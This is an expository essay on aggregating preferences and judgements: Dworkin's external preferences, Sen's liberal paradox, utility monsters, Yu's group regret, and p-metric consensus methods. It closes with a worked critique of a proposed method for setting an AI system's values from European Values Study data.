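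Dworkin thought utilitarianism appeals to us because it gives everyone's wishes equal weight. If external preferences (those about other people's lives) count, a person's chance of getting what he wants depends partly on how much other people like or respect him. Dworkin called this "a form of double counting".

Preferences about a friend's welfare illustrate the charge best. Suppose Ann and Ben both need the only dose of a medicine. Ann would gain 10 from it and Ben would gain 15, but Ann has five friends who would each gain 2 if she got it, and Ben has no friends. The total is 20 for treating Ann and 15 for treating Ben, so Ann gets the dose even though Ben would gain more from it, because the sum includes her recovery six times and his only once.

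The charge of double counting fits the town less well, because each of the 900 and each of the 100 is counted once. H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving out external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. Chang agrees that Dworkin's phrase begs the question, since including these preferences looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that they should not count. Dworkin later said that he had meant the phrase to summarise his argument, not to make it.

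Dworkin's fuller argument concerns preferences that come from a rival political theory. A Nazi, for example, wants the preferences of Jews to count for less because they are Jews. Utilitarianism gives everyone's preferences equal weight, so it has to treat the Nazi's theory as false, and Dworkin concluded that it cannot consistently help to put that theory into effect. Chang sees no contradiction, because a utilitarian can think a view false and still count the satisfaction its holders get from it. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell treat what they call tastes for fairness this way. The position is still awkward, because such a utilitarian's policies depend partly on which political beliefs are popular, including beliefs he considers baseless.

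The argument also excludes the wrong preferences. It would remove the preferences of a convinced follower of Rawls, because Rawls's theory is also a rival to utilitarianism, but keep those of a man who has no theory and likes people of his own race more than others.

### Laundering the inputs

Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, starts from the problem that utilities alone cannot distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging a sadist. His remedy is an "input filter" that removes certain preferences before the addition. A legal right applies after the addition and blocks some decisions whatever the total. The town could filter out the disapproval or give everyone a right to worship at home. Dworkin favoured rights because a vote shows what people want but not why.

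Courts sometimes exclude objectionable preferences too. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), the United States Supreme Court ruled that a state could not take a child from her divorced mother on the ground that the mother had married a man of another race. The court said that private biases might be beyond the law's reach, but that the law could not, "directly or indirectly, give them effect".

Giving such preferences less weight is not enough. At half weight the town's disapproval comes to 450, so the rite goes ahead, but 701 more disapprovers would reverse the result. Chang therefore argues that the filter must remove external preferences entirely.

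Harsanyi at first built his social total from what he called personal preferences, leaving out moral preferences. He also excluded antisocial ones, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He held that utilitarian morality rests on general goodwill towards other people, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. In his view, a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". At that stage he counted altruistic preferences, including special concern for family and friends, because he classed them as personal. By 1992, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he wanted to exclude all external preferences, kind and unkind alike.

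This exclusion conflicts with Harsanyi's own argument for the sum. In the town, his impartial observer has nine chances in ten of being a disapprover and sharing that person's tastes, so she expects to lose 0.1 from the rite and would ban it. To make her allow it, Harsanyi has to tell her in advance which tastes to ignore. Chang replaces her with an observer committed to equal concern and respect for everyone, who therefore refuses to consider an interest based on unequal concern. That is coherent, but it uses equal respect to settle a question that the sum was meant to settle. A utilitarian can answer that giving everyone equal weight was a moral standard from the start. But that standard assumed much less, since it did not require anybody to judge which of a person's wishes should count.

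The line between personal and external preferences is also hard to draw. Dworkin would not count an ascetic's wish to consume little so that others can have more, because it depends on a moral view about other people's shares. Chang points out that a planner would then have a reason to push the ascetic to consume more, or to discourage environmentalists from recycling. Kaplow and Shavell describe an opera singer who loves to please an audience but would not perform for the fee alone. If her pleasure in pleasing others doesn't count, she should not perform.

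Chang proposes counting moral convictions about the holder's own life and ignoring those about other people's lives. A woman's wish not to see pornography in the street would count, even if her reasons are moral, because it concerns what she herself sees. This rule still counts the convictions of the ascetic and the recyclers, but the 900 could get around it. If the rite moved to the main square, they could present the same disapproval as a preference about their own surroundings. A resident could even say that she wants, for herself, to live in a pious town. Preventing this requires a narrow definition of what counts as part of a person's own life, which Dworkin never gave.

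### Unanimous wishes and the liberal paradox

The filter also removes generosity. Suppose the same town considers a clinic that would cost each of 900 healthy residents 1 unit in tax and give each of 100 patients 8. The personal gains and losses again add up to −100. But the taxpayers care about the patients, and each gains 1.5 from knowing that they have treatment. Each taxpayer therefore gains 0.5 overall, so all 1,000 residents want the clinic. It is still rejected if external preferences are excluded from the sum.

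A group that does this breaks the weak Pareto principle, which requires it to prefer whatever all its members prefer. In 1970, Sen found a more general conflict between that principle and personal liberty, now called the liberal paradox. In his example, two men, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would rather Prude were made to read it. The utilities in this table are invented to fit those rankings.

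| Who reads the book | Prude | Lewd | Sum | Sum of preferences about one's own reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Prude | 5 | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Lewd | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If each man decides what he himself reads, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it. But both of them would prefer Prude to read it. A group that tries to respect both liberty and unanimity therefore ends up with a circular ranking. "Lewd" ranks above "nobody" because that choice is Lewd's, "nobody" ranks above "Prude" because that choice is Prude's, and "Prude" ranks above "Lewd" because both men prefer it. The ordinary sum avoids the circle by ranking "Prude" highest, even though Prude hates the book. The laundered sum in the last column ranks "Lewd" highest, even though both men prefer "Prude".

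Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule. Kaplow and Shavell instead argued that we should give up any principle that gives weight to something other than utilities, because such a principle must sometimes make everybody worse off.

Chang thinks we can keep both if people are free to waive their rights. Prude can agree to read the book on condition that Lewd does not, and then nobody has a complaint. More generally, Chang gives unanimous preferences priority and applies the filter only when people disagree. The town would then build the clinic, because everyone wants it, and allow the rite, because 100 people object to a ban. Chang admits that his proposal violates some conditions that social choice theorists impose on a group's ranking. In a simple version, a single taxpayer who stopped caring about the patients could block the clinic, because the town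 would no longer be unanimous, so the filter would apply, and the laundered total is still −100.

### One person who outweighs everyone

The problems so far have come from many people with weak preferences, but the sum can also go wrong when one person has an enormous amount at stake. Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being who always gains far more utility from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Suppose 100 people share £10,000. For 99 of them, utility is the square root of income, and the hundredth gets a hundred times as much utility from any income. Total utility is greatest when he gets about £9,902 and the others get about 99p each. The same arithmetic gave the disabled person less money than her neighbour in the previous section.

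How objectionable this is depends on what the numbers measure. d'Aspremont (1994), in *Welfarism and Interpersonal Comparisons*, asks whether the bigger part of a cake should go to the person who likes cake more or to the one who is hungrier. Enjoying cake enormously seems a poor reason to leave others with very little. But someone in agony who needs an expensive drug also gets far more out of money than other people, and most of us would want her to have the money.

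Parfit replied to Nozick that we cannot imagine a life millions of times better than our own, so our reaction to the utility monster is unreliable. That may be true of happiness, but it does not carry over to convictions, because there is no obvious limit to how much a person can claim, or sincerely believe, is at stake. Suppose that 899 of the town's disapprovers stop minding about the rite, while the last believes that it endangers every soul in the town. If she loses 1,000 when the town allows the rite, the total changes by 800 − 1,000 = −200, so her conviction alone is enough to get it banned.

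Moore and colleagues call this bias towards the strong opinions of small groups "fanaticism" and list it among the drawbacks of the sum. Philosophers also use the word in discussing how to act when we are unsure which moral theory is right. If we weight each theory's verdict by our confidence in it, a theory we think 1 per cent likely, with a million units at stake (10,000 after weighting), outweighs one we think 99 per cent likely, with 100 units at stake (99 after weighting).

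Moore and colleagues consider the Nash product less fanatical. They set everyone's lowest utility at 1. Banning the rite then multiplies the believer's utility by 1,001, but allowing it multiplies the utility of each of 100 people by 9, and so multiplies the product by 9^100. The Nash product therefore allows the rite despite the believer's strong conviction. In the original town, however, a ban doubles the utility of 900 people, and 2^900 is far larger than 9^100, so the mild disapproval of many people is still enough to ban the rite.

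Scaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 has the same effect. With only two options, each person gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other, so the result is a majority vote. The believer loses by 100 to 1 even when the others are nearly indifferent, but the 900 win by 900 to 100.

### What a cap costs

A simpler defence against utility monsters is to cap how much any one person's gain or loss can count. With a cap of 10, the believer's loss counts as 10 instead of 1,000, and the rite goes ahead. A cap can also protect the worst-off. In the example of five people and four policies, capping each person's utility at 8 reduces A's total from 41 to 33, while B's total stays at 38, so B wins.

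But the last 2 units no longer count for the four people who have 10 under A. The capped sum therefore ranks A equal to a policy that gives 8, 8, 8, 8 and 1, although four people do better under A and nobody does worse. This violates strong Pareto. A curve that flattens gradually, such as the Kolm–Pollak rule's, avoids this because every gain still adds to the sum. However, it limits only how much a person's good fortune can count, so a being with a vast capacity for suffering could still outweigh everyone. If we limit losses as well, the sum will hardly distinguish agony from moderate pain once both are past the limit.

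Caps cause further trouble when there is risk. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about how an AI system should combine people's preferences, warns readers who dislike the sum because of utility monsters that any alternative can lead to a choice that is bad for everyone. For example, suppose Ann and Ben can either have 7 each or toss a coin that gives one of them 20 and the other nothing. Each expects 10 from the toss and prefers it. With the cap of 8, the sum is 8 for the toss and 14 for the certain outcome, so the group refuses a gamble that both members want. An egalitarian might welcome that decision, but for reasons unrelated to utility monsters.

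### Whether conviction is welfare

Before limiting the believer's 1,000, we can ask whether it belongs in a sum of welfare at all. Sen distinguished sympathy, where another person's situation affects one's own welfare, from commitment, where one acts on a principle. Ng (1999), in *Utility, Informed Preference, or Happiness*, similarly divides altruism into a "minding effect", the happiness people get from seeing others happy or helping them to be happy, and a "concerning effect", a concern for others' welfare beyond any such happiness. Ng would count the minding effect but not the concerning effect, because the total already includes the welfare that people are concerned about.

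The same idea applies to disapproval. If each of the 900 loses 0.3 through discomfort at the rite, and the other 0.7 is only a judgement that it is wrong, their welfare falls by 270 in total and the rite goes ahead. The town would ban it only if discomfort made up more than eight-ninths of their loss. Williams suggested ignoring even the discomfort when it comes only from views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. Bentham could hardly have agreed, since he counted pain whatever its cause.

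The distinction is harder to draw if welfare means satisfied preferences. Harsanyi argued that people want real achievements and real love, not just the belief that they have them. By the same reasoning, a ban could satisfy the believer's preference even if she never heard about it. Harsanyi left external preferences out of the social total, whether or not they belong in her own utility. According to Voorhoeve, the philosopher Richard Arneson instead restricted the concept of welfare itself, equating a person's welfare with the satisfaction of her ideally rational, self-regarding preferences. On that definition, the believer's 1,000 counts as welfare only to the extent that it reflects an effect on her own life.

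Offering her lotteries would not settle the question. If she would accept a 50% chance of death to stop the rite, von Neumann and Morgenstern's method assigns a ban very high utility for her. This utility measures how much she would give up, not how badly she would fare if her neighbours carried on in secret. Her willingness to die for the cause suggests that she isn't pursuing her own welfare.

The believer would probably not describe her conviction as a claim to welfare either. She thinks the rite is wrong and would be just as wrong if it did not bother her. The political philosopher Brian Barry, whom Chang quotes, thought a utilitarian would be "rather eccentric" to count Barry's own judgement about social welfare as part of that welfare. The believer would drop her objection entirely if she came to think she was mistaken, but someone in pain still hurts after learning that the pain has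 no good cause. A group should therefore treat her conviction much as it treats a member's forecast, by asking whether it is right.

Excluding all convictions would be a mistake, because the 100 have them too. Their 8 units come mostly from a belief about how they ought to worship, and a group that ignored this would be treating the centre of their lives as less important than a taste in coffee. The convictions of the 900 differ in being about other people's lives, which brings back the problem of distinguishing such convictions from those about one's own life.

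Kaneko and Nzitat (2007) give each person private and ethical preferences and combine them in two steps. Everyone's private preferences go into each person's ethical preferences, which then go into society's. The believer could no longer enter her view of the rite as a private loss, but she could still express it as an ethical judgement alongside 999 others. The group would then have to decide how much extra weight to give a judgement for being strongly held. If the second step also adds up the judgements with no limit on their strength, she can still outweigh everyone else.

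## Adding up disagreement: the Benthamite consensus of judgements

A group that treats strong convictions as judgements instead of welfare still has to combine them. The town could ask each of its 1,000 residents to rate how acceptable the private rite is, from 0 to 1. The Benthamite consensus is the group rating with the smallest total distance from the residents' ratings. If 899 residents choose 0.5, the 100 worshippers choose 1 and the believer who fears for every soul chooses 0, the consensus is 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if the believer chose 0.4. She can no longer outweigh everyone else, as she could when the town added up utilities, so the Benthamite consensus is a different rule from Bentham's sum.

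### Yu's group regret

The mathematics comes from Yu (1973), in *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, and it began with utilities, not opinions. Yu took the highest utility that each member could get from any option and called the list of these the "utopia point". A group can rarely reach it, because its members have different favourites. A member's regret under an option is the gap between her utility there and her utility at the utopia point. The group then chooses the option with the least group regret:

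group regret = [(y1* − y1)^p + (y2* − y2)^p + ... + (yn* − yn)^p]^(1/p)

Here y1 is the first member's utility under the option, y1* is her utility at the utopia point, and p is at least 1. The larger p is, the more the biggest regrets count, and as p approaches infinity, only the biggest one counts.

In the example of five people and four policies, the utopia point is 11, 11, 11, 10 and 7.

| Policy | Individual regrets | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
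|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 0, 6 | 9 | 6.2 | 6 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 5.7 | 3 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 3, 0 | 15 | 7.5 | 4 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 10, 7 | 17 | 12.2 | 10 |

With p = 1, group regret is 50 (the total at the utopia point) minus W, so the option with the largest total has the least regret and the group chooses A. Yu's rule at p = 1 is therefore the total-welfare criterion. At p = ∞, the rule selects B, because nobody there falls more than 3 short of their best outcome. This is close to maximin, but maximin selects C. The two rules can differ because the person with the most regret need not be the person who is worst off.

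Yu and Leitmann (1974), in *Compromise Solutions, Domination Structures, and Salukvadze's Solution*, report that in a group of two, under mild conditions, raising p lowers both the members' total utility and the largest individual regret. They therefore treat p as a way to balance the two. They also warn that stretching one person's utility scale has the same effect as giving that person more weight, and call this a defect. The sum had the same problem when the fifth person's numbers were doubled.

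### From utilities to judgements

González-Pachón and Romero kept Yu's formula but changed what it measures. In *Distance-based consensus methods* (1999), they had already studied committees that rank options, minimising either the committees' total disagreement or the largest disagreement. In *The design of socially optimal decisions in a consensus scenario* (2011), they adapted Yu's distances to seek compromises between the majority principle and respect for minorities. Their paper on Bentham, Marx and Rawls followed in 2016.

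The method has four steps.

1. Each member compares the items in pairs. For two values j and k, member i gives a number Ri(j,k). On a scale from 0 to 1, for example, 0.5 means indifference and 0.75 means a moderate preference for j.
2. Pick a possible group judgement R(j,k) for every pair.
3. Measure how far it is from all the members' judgements taken together.
4. Search for the group judgement that makes this distance as small as possible.

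Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2024), in *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making*, write the distance as

[sum over all members i and all pairs j, k of wi^p × |Ri(j,k) − R(j,k)|^p]^(1/p)

where wi is the member's weight, which they describe as social influence. They put a minus sign in front and treat the result as the group's utility. At p = 1 it is minus the weighted sum of all disagreements, which they label the Benthamite principle of "maximum freedom", although nothing in the formula measures what anybody is free to do. They label p = ∞ the Rawlsian principle of "maximum fairness".

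The Marxian principle of "maximum equity" requires every member's weighted disagreement to be the same:

w1 × |R1(j,k) − R(j,k)| = w2 × |R2(j,k) − R(j,k)| = ... = wn × |Rn(j,k) − R(j,k)|

With equal weights, two camps at 0.2 and 0.9 can meet this condition at 0.55, which is equally far from both. If a third camp says 0.5, no rating is equally far from all three. Salas-Molina and colleagues acknowledge that the condition will probably have no solution, in which case one can only make the disagreements as equal as possible. Lera-Leri and colleagues omit the condition for this reason.

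The Rawlsian label covers two calculations. One finds the largest gap between any member and the group on any single comparison. The other adds up each member's gaps over all the comparisons and finds the member with the largest total. Suppose the group's judgement differs from Ann's by 0.4 on each of ten comparisons, and from Ben's by 0.5 on one comparison and not at all on the other nine. Ben is worst off by the first calculation and Ann by the second. Salas-Molina and colleagues give both as the Rawlsian solution. Only the second compares people, and even it has little to do with Rawls's own principle, because the member who disagrees most with the group may be its richest.

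### The median, the mean and the midpoint

For a single comparison with no further constraints, each of the three best-known values of p gives a familiar kind of average. For example, a group might have seven members with equal weights, four of whom say 0.2 and three of whom say 0.9.

With p = 1, moving the group's rating up from 0.2 to 0.3 puts it 0.1 further from the four members at 0.2 and 0.1 nearer to the three at 0.9, so total disagreement rises by 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The total keeps rising with each further step, from 2.1 at 0.2 to 2.8 at 0.9, and the Benthamite consensus is 0.2. In general, moving the rating up reduces the total as long as the members above it have more weight than those at or below it. The total is smallest at the weighted median, where neither side has more than half the weight.

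With p = 2, the group minimises the sum of squared gaps:

(r1 − r)² + (r2 − r)² + ... + (rn − r)²

The slope of this expression is −2 times the sum of the gaps ri − r. It is zero when the positive and negative gaps cancel, which happens when r is the mean. Here the mean is (4 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.9) ÷ 7 = 0.5. Lera-Leri and colleagues prove the same result for whole tables of judgements, with a weighted mean in every cell.

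With p = ∞, only the member furthest from the group's rating matters. Moving the rating towards that member reduces the largest disagreement until somebody on the other side is equally far away, so the consensus is the midpoint between the lowest and highest ratings, 0.55.

| Members' ratings | p = 1 (median) | p = 2 (mean) | p = ∞ (midpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.2, three at 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
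| Four at 0.2, three at 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Six at 0.2, one at 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Three at 0.2, four at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

In the second row the minority is more extreme, but the Benthamite consensus stays at 0.2. It would also be 0.2 if the three had said 0.3. In the last row one person has changed sides, and the consensus jumps from 0.2 to 0.9. The midpoint has the opposite fault, since one dissenter among seven moves it as far as three do.

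Intermediate values of p produce intermediate results, with most of the change at low values of p. For the first row, the result is 0.45 at p = 1.5 and 0.52 at p = 3. Salas-Molina and colleagues concede that values other than 1, 2 and infinity are hard to interpret as ethical principles.

### A majority vote on ratings

The Benthamite consensus on a single rating is the median, which is also what a majority vote would choose. If everyone prefers group ratings closer to their own, the median never loses a vote against another rating, because at least half the members have ratings at or below it and vote against anything higher, and at least half have ratings at or above it and vote against anything lower. The economist Duncan Black published this result in 1948. It depends only on the order of the ratings, not the size of the gaps between them, so stretching one part of the scale would leave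 the same person's rating in the middle.

When Pivato compared the two rules, he associated the sum with the mean and majority rule with the median. In the p-metric method, however, Bentham's name is attached to the median. Lera-Leri and colleagues describe their p = 1 solution as best "from the point of view of the majority", a description that is more accurate than their claim about total welfare.

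Salas-Molina and colleagues confuse majority preference with total welfare in their example of a city choosing between a car park and a bicycle lane. They conclude that the car park gives the greatest welfare on the Benthamite principle because most residents drive. But if 60 drivers would each gain 1 unit from the car park and 40 cyclists would each gain 2 from the lane, the totals are 60 and 80, so the lane is the better choice by Bentham's criterion. Yu and Leitmann had already treated simple majority rule as a case of p = 1, which is correct if everyone's utility is 1 for the option they favour and 0 for the other.

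The median has one great advantage over the mean, which is that members gain nothing by exaggerating. If the three members at 0.9 report 1.0 instead, the mean moves towards them, from 0.5 to 0.54, and the midpoint moves further, but the median doesn't change. A member whose true rating is above the median can shift the median only by reporting a number below it, which moves it away from the member's own rating. This protection against tactics gives a group that expects its members to overstate their views a good reason to use p = 1, but it isn't an argument from total welfare.

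### When the Benthamite label is correct

Minimising total disagreement maximises the sum of utilities if each member's utility has the form

ui = ai − b × |ri − r|

where ai is any constant and b is the same positive number for everybody. The ai drop out when we compare two ratings, as they did in the section on measurement, and total utility is highest where total distance is lowest. This formula contains two assumptions, apart from the assumption that closeness to the group's judgement is what members' utility consists of.

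The first is that loss grows in proportion to distance, so that a gap of 0.6 is twice as bad as a gap of 0.3. But people may mind small gaps very little and large ones a great deal. If their loss is the square of the distance, the sum of utilities is largest at the mean, and a strict follower of Bentham should choose 0.5 for the seven members. In the terms of the p-metric method, she would have moved from p = 1 towards Rawls, although she has only added up utilities. If loss grows as the fourth power of distance, the sum is largest at 0.53. If loss is the same for any disagreement, however small, the sum is largest at the most common rating.

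This happens because, for any finite p, the root at the end of the distance formula does not affect which judgement comes out best. With equal weights, the group is minimising a plain sum of |ri − r|^p. We can read p = 2 either as an equal-weighted sum for people whose losses are squared distances, or as a rule for people whose losses are simple distances, adopted by a group that wants to give priority to whoever loses most. The formula that runs from the sum to maximin separated people's losses from the group's priorities, because it started with everyone's utility and its parameter r expressed only the priorities. In the p-metric method, p can represent either, and we cannot tell which from the consensus alone.

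On Harsanyi's view of utility, members' attitudes to gambles could help distinguish adding up utilities from giving priority to those with the largest losses. A member might have to choose between a certain gap of 0.35 between her rating and the group's, and a coin toss that makes the gap either 0 or 0.7. If her loss equals the gap, she is indifferent. If her loss is the gap squared, the toss has an expected loss of 0.245 and the certain gap a loss of about 0.12, so she takes the certain gap. When every member's loss is the gap squared, a group that uses p = 2 is only adding up utilities. To also give priority to those with the largest losses, it has to use a larger p.

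The other assumption is that b is the same for everyone. If b differs between members, total welfare is highest at the median weighted by each member's b. Suppose a unit of distance matters twice as much to the three members at 0.9 as to the four at 0.2. The weights are then 6 against 4, so the consensus is 0.9. The minority wins whenever a unit of distance matters more than 4/3 as much to its members as to the others, which is the same condition as in Bentham's argument of 1829.

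Strength of feeling can therefore count at p = 1 only through the weights. A person's rating doesn't show it, since someone who answers 0.5 may care passionately about balancing two values, while someone who answers 1.0 may hardly care. The published formulas use the weights for social influence, such as the size of a country's population. For the consensus to be truly Benthamite, a group would also have to ask its members how much the answer matters to them, which would bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

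Rankings make the unit even harder to interpret. If members only put options in order, the distance is usually the number of places by which two rankings differ. *A general framework for distance-based consensus in ordinal ranking models* addresses the common criticism that this treats positions in a list as values. The paper builds models that attach a worth to each position, shows that they are equivalent to the conventional ones for every p from 1 upwards, and offers this as some validation of the usual practice. This result answers the criticism, but it does not show that moving an option down one place reduces every member's welfare by the same amount.

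### More than one best answer

The Benthamite consensus is often a range. If two members say 0.2 and two say 0.9, every rating from 0.2 to 0.9 has a total disagreement of 1.4, because moving towards one pair means moving equally far from the other. Adding up disagreement therefore rates adopting one side's view completely the same as meeting halfway. Yu and Leitmann guarantee a single solution only when p is greater than 1 and finite, and the set of possible outcomes has a suitable shape.

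The range of optimal judgements can be worse at p = ∞. Two members might disagree completely on one comparison, at 0 and 1, and both say 0.3 on another. The largest gap is then at least 0.5, and the group reaches that minimum by choosing 0.5 on the first comparison. On the second, it can choose anything from 0 to 0.8 without creating a larger gap, so 0.8 counts as optimal even though both members said 0.3. The p = 1 solution has to be 0.3 on the second comparison, so it at least respects unanimous judgements.

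Users also have to check how a formula treats the weights. Lera-Leri and colleagues raise each gap to the power p and then multiply it by wi. Salas-Molina and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, multiply it by wi^p instead. Suppose a member with weight 2 says 0.2 and a member with weight 1 says 0.9.

| | Weight wi | Weight wi^p |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| p = 2 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
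| p = ∞ | 0.55 | 0.43 |

The two versions agree only in the Benthamite case, p = 1. Weighting by wi has no effect at p = ∞, as Lera-Leri and colleagues point out, so the largest country has no more influence than the smallest. Weighting by wi^p still has an effect at p = ∞, but at p = 2 it makes someone with double weight count four times as much.

The right version depends on what a weight stands for. If it is a number of people, a weight of 2 should give the same answer as listing two people separately. Two people at 0.2 and one at 0.9 have a mean of 0.43 and a midpoint of 0.55, so only the first version passes this test. If the weight measures how much a unit of distance matters to a member, it belongs inside the power with the distance, and the second version is correct.

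### Judgements that do not fit together

A group that settles several comparisons by taking the median of each one separately can contradict itself. In the next table, Ann, Ben and Cleo each compare three values consistently, and 0.5 again means indifference. Ann's preferences for freedom over security and for security over fairness are each 0.2 above indifference, so her preference for freedom over fairness should be 0.4 above it. Her preference for fairness over freedom should then be 0.4 below indifference, at 0.1. For anyone consistent in this way, the three numbers in the table add up to 1.5.

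| | Freedom over security | Security over fairness | Fairness over freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Cleo | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Median | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The medians put freedom above security, security above fairness and fairness above freedom, which is a Condorcet cycle. The means are consistent here, but they aren't always. On another common scale, members say how many times more important one item is than another, so a member who answers 3 in one direction answers 1/3 in the other. If a second member gives the opposite answers, the mean is about 1.67 in both directions, and each item comes out as more important than the other.

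The method deals with this through a set of constraints on the group's judgement, which Salas-Molina and colleagues call F. When members rank m options, the constraints require the group to give each option a score between 1 and m, with all the scores adding up to m(m + 1)/2. A cycle is then impossible because the scores put the options in order. For graded comparisons, the constraints they list only keep each number within the limits of the scale, so they allow 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. A group that wants consistent comparisons has to add that requirement itself. Lera-Leri and colleagues add no constraints, which can't cause a cycle in their European example because it has only two values.

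Requiring consistency increases the total disagreement. Counting each comparison in one direction, the medians in the table leave a total of 1.8. If we require the three numbers to add up to 1.5, the lowest possible total is 2.4. The group can reach that total by choosing 0.5 for every comparison, or by adopting any one member's three judgements unchanged, whether Ann's, Ben's or Cleo's. The Benthamite consensus thus includes both complete indifference between the values and complete deference to any one member. The group needs some other principle to choose among these options, or else the choice will depend on arbitrary details of its software.

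A different kind of conflict can arise when a group settles its values in one step and its ratings of actions in another, as in the method of Lera-Leri and colleagues. Suppose three people rate a dam's effects on nature and on prosperity, on a scale from −1 to 1. The first cares only about nature and rates the dam −1 for nature and 1 for prosperity. The second cares only about prosperity and rates it 1 for nature and −1 for prosperity. The third gives the two values equal weight and rates the dam 1 for both. If we weight each person's ratings by how much that person cares about each value and add them, the first two people reject the dam with a score of −1 and the third approves of it with a score of 1. But the median weights are equal and both median ratings are 1, so the dam gets the highest possible score under the consensus value system. Consistency constraints on the comparisons between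 values would not help, because the three people's weights are already consistent. The group has to decide whether it wants to agree on its reasons or on what to do. It should take the median of the three verdicts, and so reject the dam, only if it wants to agree on what to do.

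## What the Benthamite consensus gives on real value data

In 2022 Lera-Leri and colleagues tried out their two-step method for choosing an AI system's values on data from the European Values Study, a large survey of Europeans' views on subjects such as well-being, solidarity and democracy. They used answers to only three of its questions, from 34 countries, and said they were illustrating the method rather than describing European values.

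### Religion, adoption and divorce in 34 countries

The first question was how important religion was in people's lives. Lera-Leri and colleagues took the share who called it important as the country's preference for "religiosity" over "permissiveness", so Poland has a preference of 0.80 and the Czech Republic one of 0.22. The other two questions were whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, which they treated as a judgement on adoption, and whether divorce can be justified. For each action, they took the average answer of a country's religious citizens, on a scale from −1 to 1, as the country's judgement by the value of religiosity, and the average answer of its other citizens as its judgement by the value of permissiveness.

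They then calculated the consensus twice, first with every country counting equally and then with weights proportional to population.

| | Equal weights, p = 1 | Population weights, p = 1 | Either weights, p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for religiosity | 0.504 | 0.444 | 0.580 |
| Adoption, judged by religiosity | −0.288 | 0.007 | −0.158 |
| Divorce, judged by religiosity | 0.013 | 0.123 | 0.029 |
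| Adoption, judged by permissiveness | −0.054 | 0.187 | −0.077 |
| Divorce, judged by permissiveness | 0.318 | 0.503 | 0.234 |

The 0.580 in the last column is the midpoint between the Czech Republic's 0.22 and Georgia's 0.94. The answers from the other 32 countries could have been anywhere between those two without changing it.

The 0.504 in the first column does not establish a preference for religiosity, although Lera-Leri and colleagues read it as a barely noticeable one. In their country figures, seventeen countries are below 0.5 and seventeen are above it, and the closest on either side are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51. Because the countries are evenly split, total disagreement is 6.14 at every point from 0.48 to 0.51. A slight preference for permissiveness, complete indifference and a slight preference for religiosity are therefore equally good Benthamite answers, and 0.504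 is just where the algorithm stopped. Likewise, for adoption judged by religiosity, any rating from −0.41 to −0.27 would do as well as the −0.288 in the table.

At p = ∞ the range of equally good answers can be much wider. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, repeated the European calculation and got the same results at p = 1, but at p = ∞ they got 0.159 instead of 0.234 for the judgement of divorce by permissiveness. Both numbers are correct. The widest disagreement in the data is over adoption, which non-religious citizens rate at 0.70 in Iceland and −0.85 in Azerbaijan, so any consensus must be at least 0.775 away from some country. Non-religious citizens' ratings of divorce range only from −0.45 in Armenia to 0.76 in Sweden. Any group rating of divorce from about −0.02 to 0.33 is within 0.775 of every country, so it is optimal.

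### Who the members are

Switching from equal weights to population weights reverses the preference between the two values at p = 1. It also moves the judgement of adoption under religiosity from clear disapproval (−0.288) to almost exactly neutral (0.007). The countries' own judgements are the same in both cases, and Lera-Leri and colleagues attribute the shift to Germany, France and Great Britain, which are populous and prefer permissiveness. For this judgement, the choice of weights matters more than the choice between the "Benthamite" and "Rawlsian" principles. Changing the weights at p = 1 moves the result by 0.295, while going from p = 1 to p = ∞ moves it by 0.130 with equal weights and 0.165 with population weights.

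The paper calls p the ethical principle and the weights "social influence", but choosing the weights is also a moral decision, because it determines whether the group's members are states or people. Equal weights make sense if the members are states, as in an international body where each has one vote, but they give one Icelander as much influence as more than two hundred Germans. If the members are people, population weights come closer to Bentham's "everybody to count for one".

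The two choices also interact. With population weights, permissiveness is still narrowly ahead at p = 2 (0.495), but religiosity is ahead at p = 3 (0.521). Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest finding the value of p whose consensus is equally far from the two extremes, and calling anything below it utilitarian and anything above it egalitarian. In the European data, this value differs between the two steps of the method. With population weights, p = 2.5 is on the egalitarian side for judgements of actions but slightly on the utilitarian side for preferences between values, so a group that uses the same p for both steps may be applying a different principle in each.

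### Minorities inside a country's average

Even with population weights, people do not count equally, because the method combines national averages. The 20 per cent of Poles who do not call religion important lower Poland's figure from 1 to 0.80, but the method does not count them as members who disagree with the consensus.

The size of this effect can be worked out from the results at p = 2, where the consensus is the mean of the national shares, weighted by population. That mean is about 49.5 per cent, which is roughly the share of all the people in the 34 countries who call religion important. If each person were a member of the group, with a rating of 1 for religiosity or 0 for permissiveness, the Benthamite consensus would be 0, a total preference for permissiveness, on a majority of 50.5 to 49.5. Averaging within countries first gives 0.444, which is more moderate only because it hides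 how divided each country is.

Averaging within each country first can also put the group on the minority's side. If 40, 40 and 100 per cent of people in three countries of equal size call religion important, the median of the national figures is 40 per cent, which puts the group on the permissive side, although 60 per cent of all the people call religion important.

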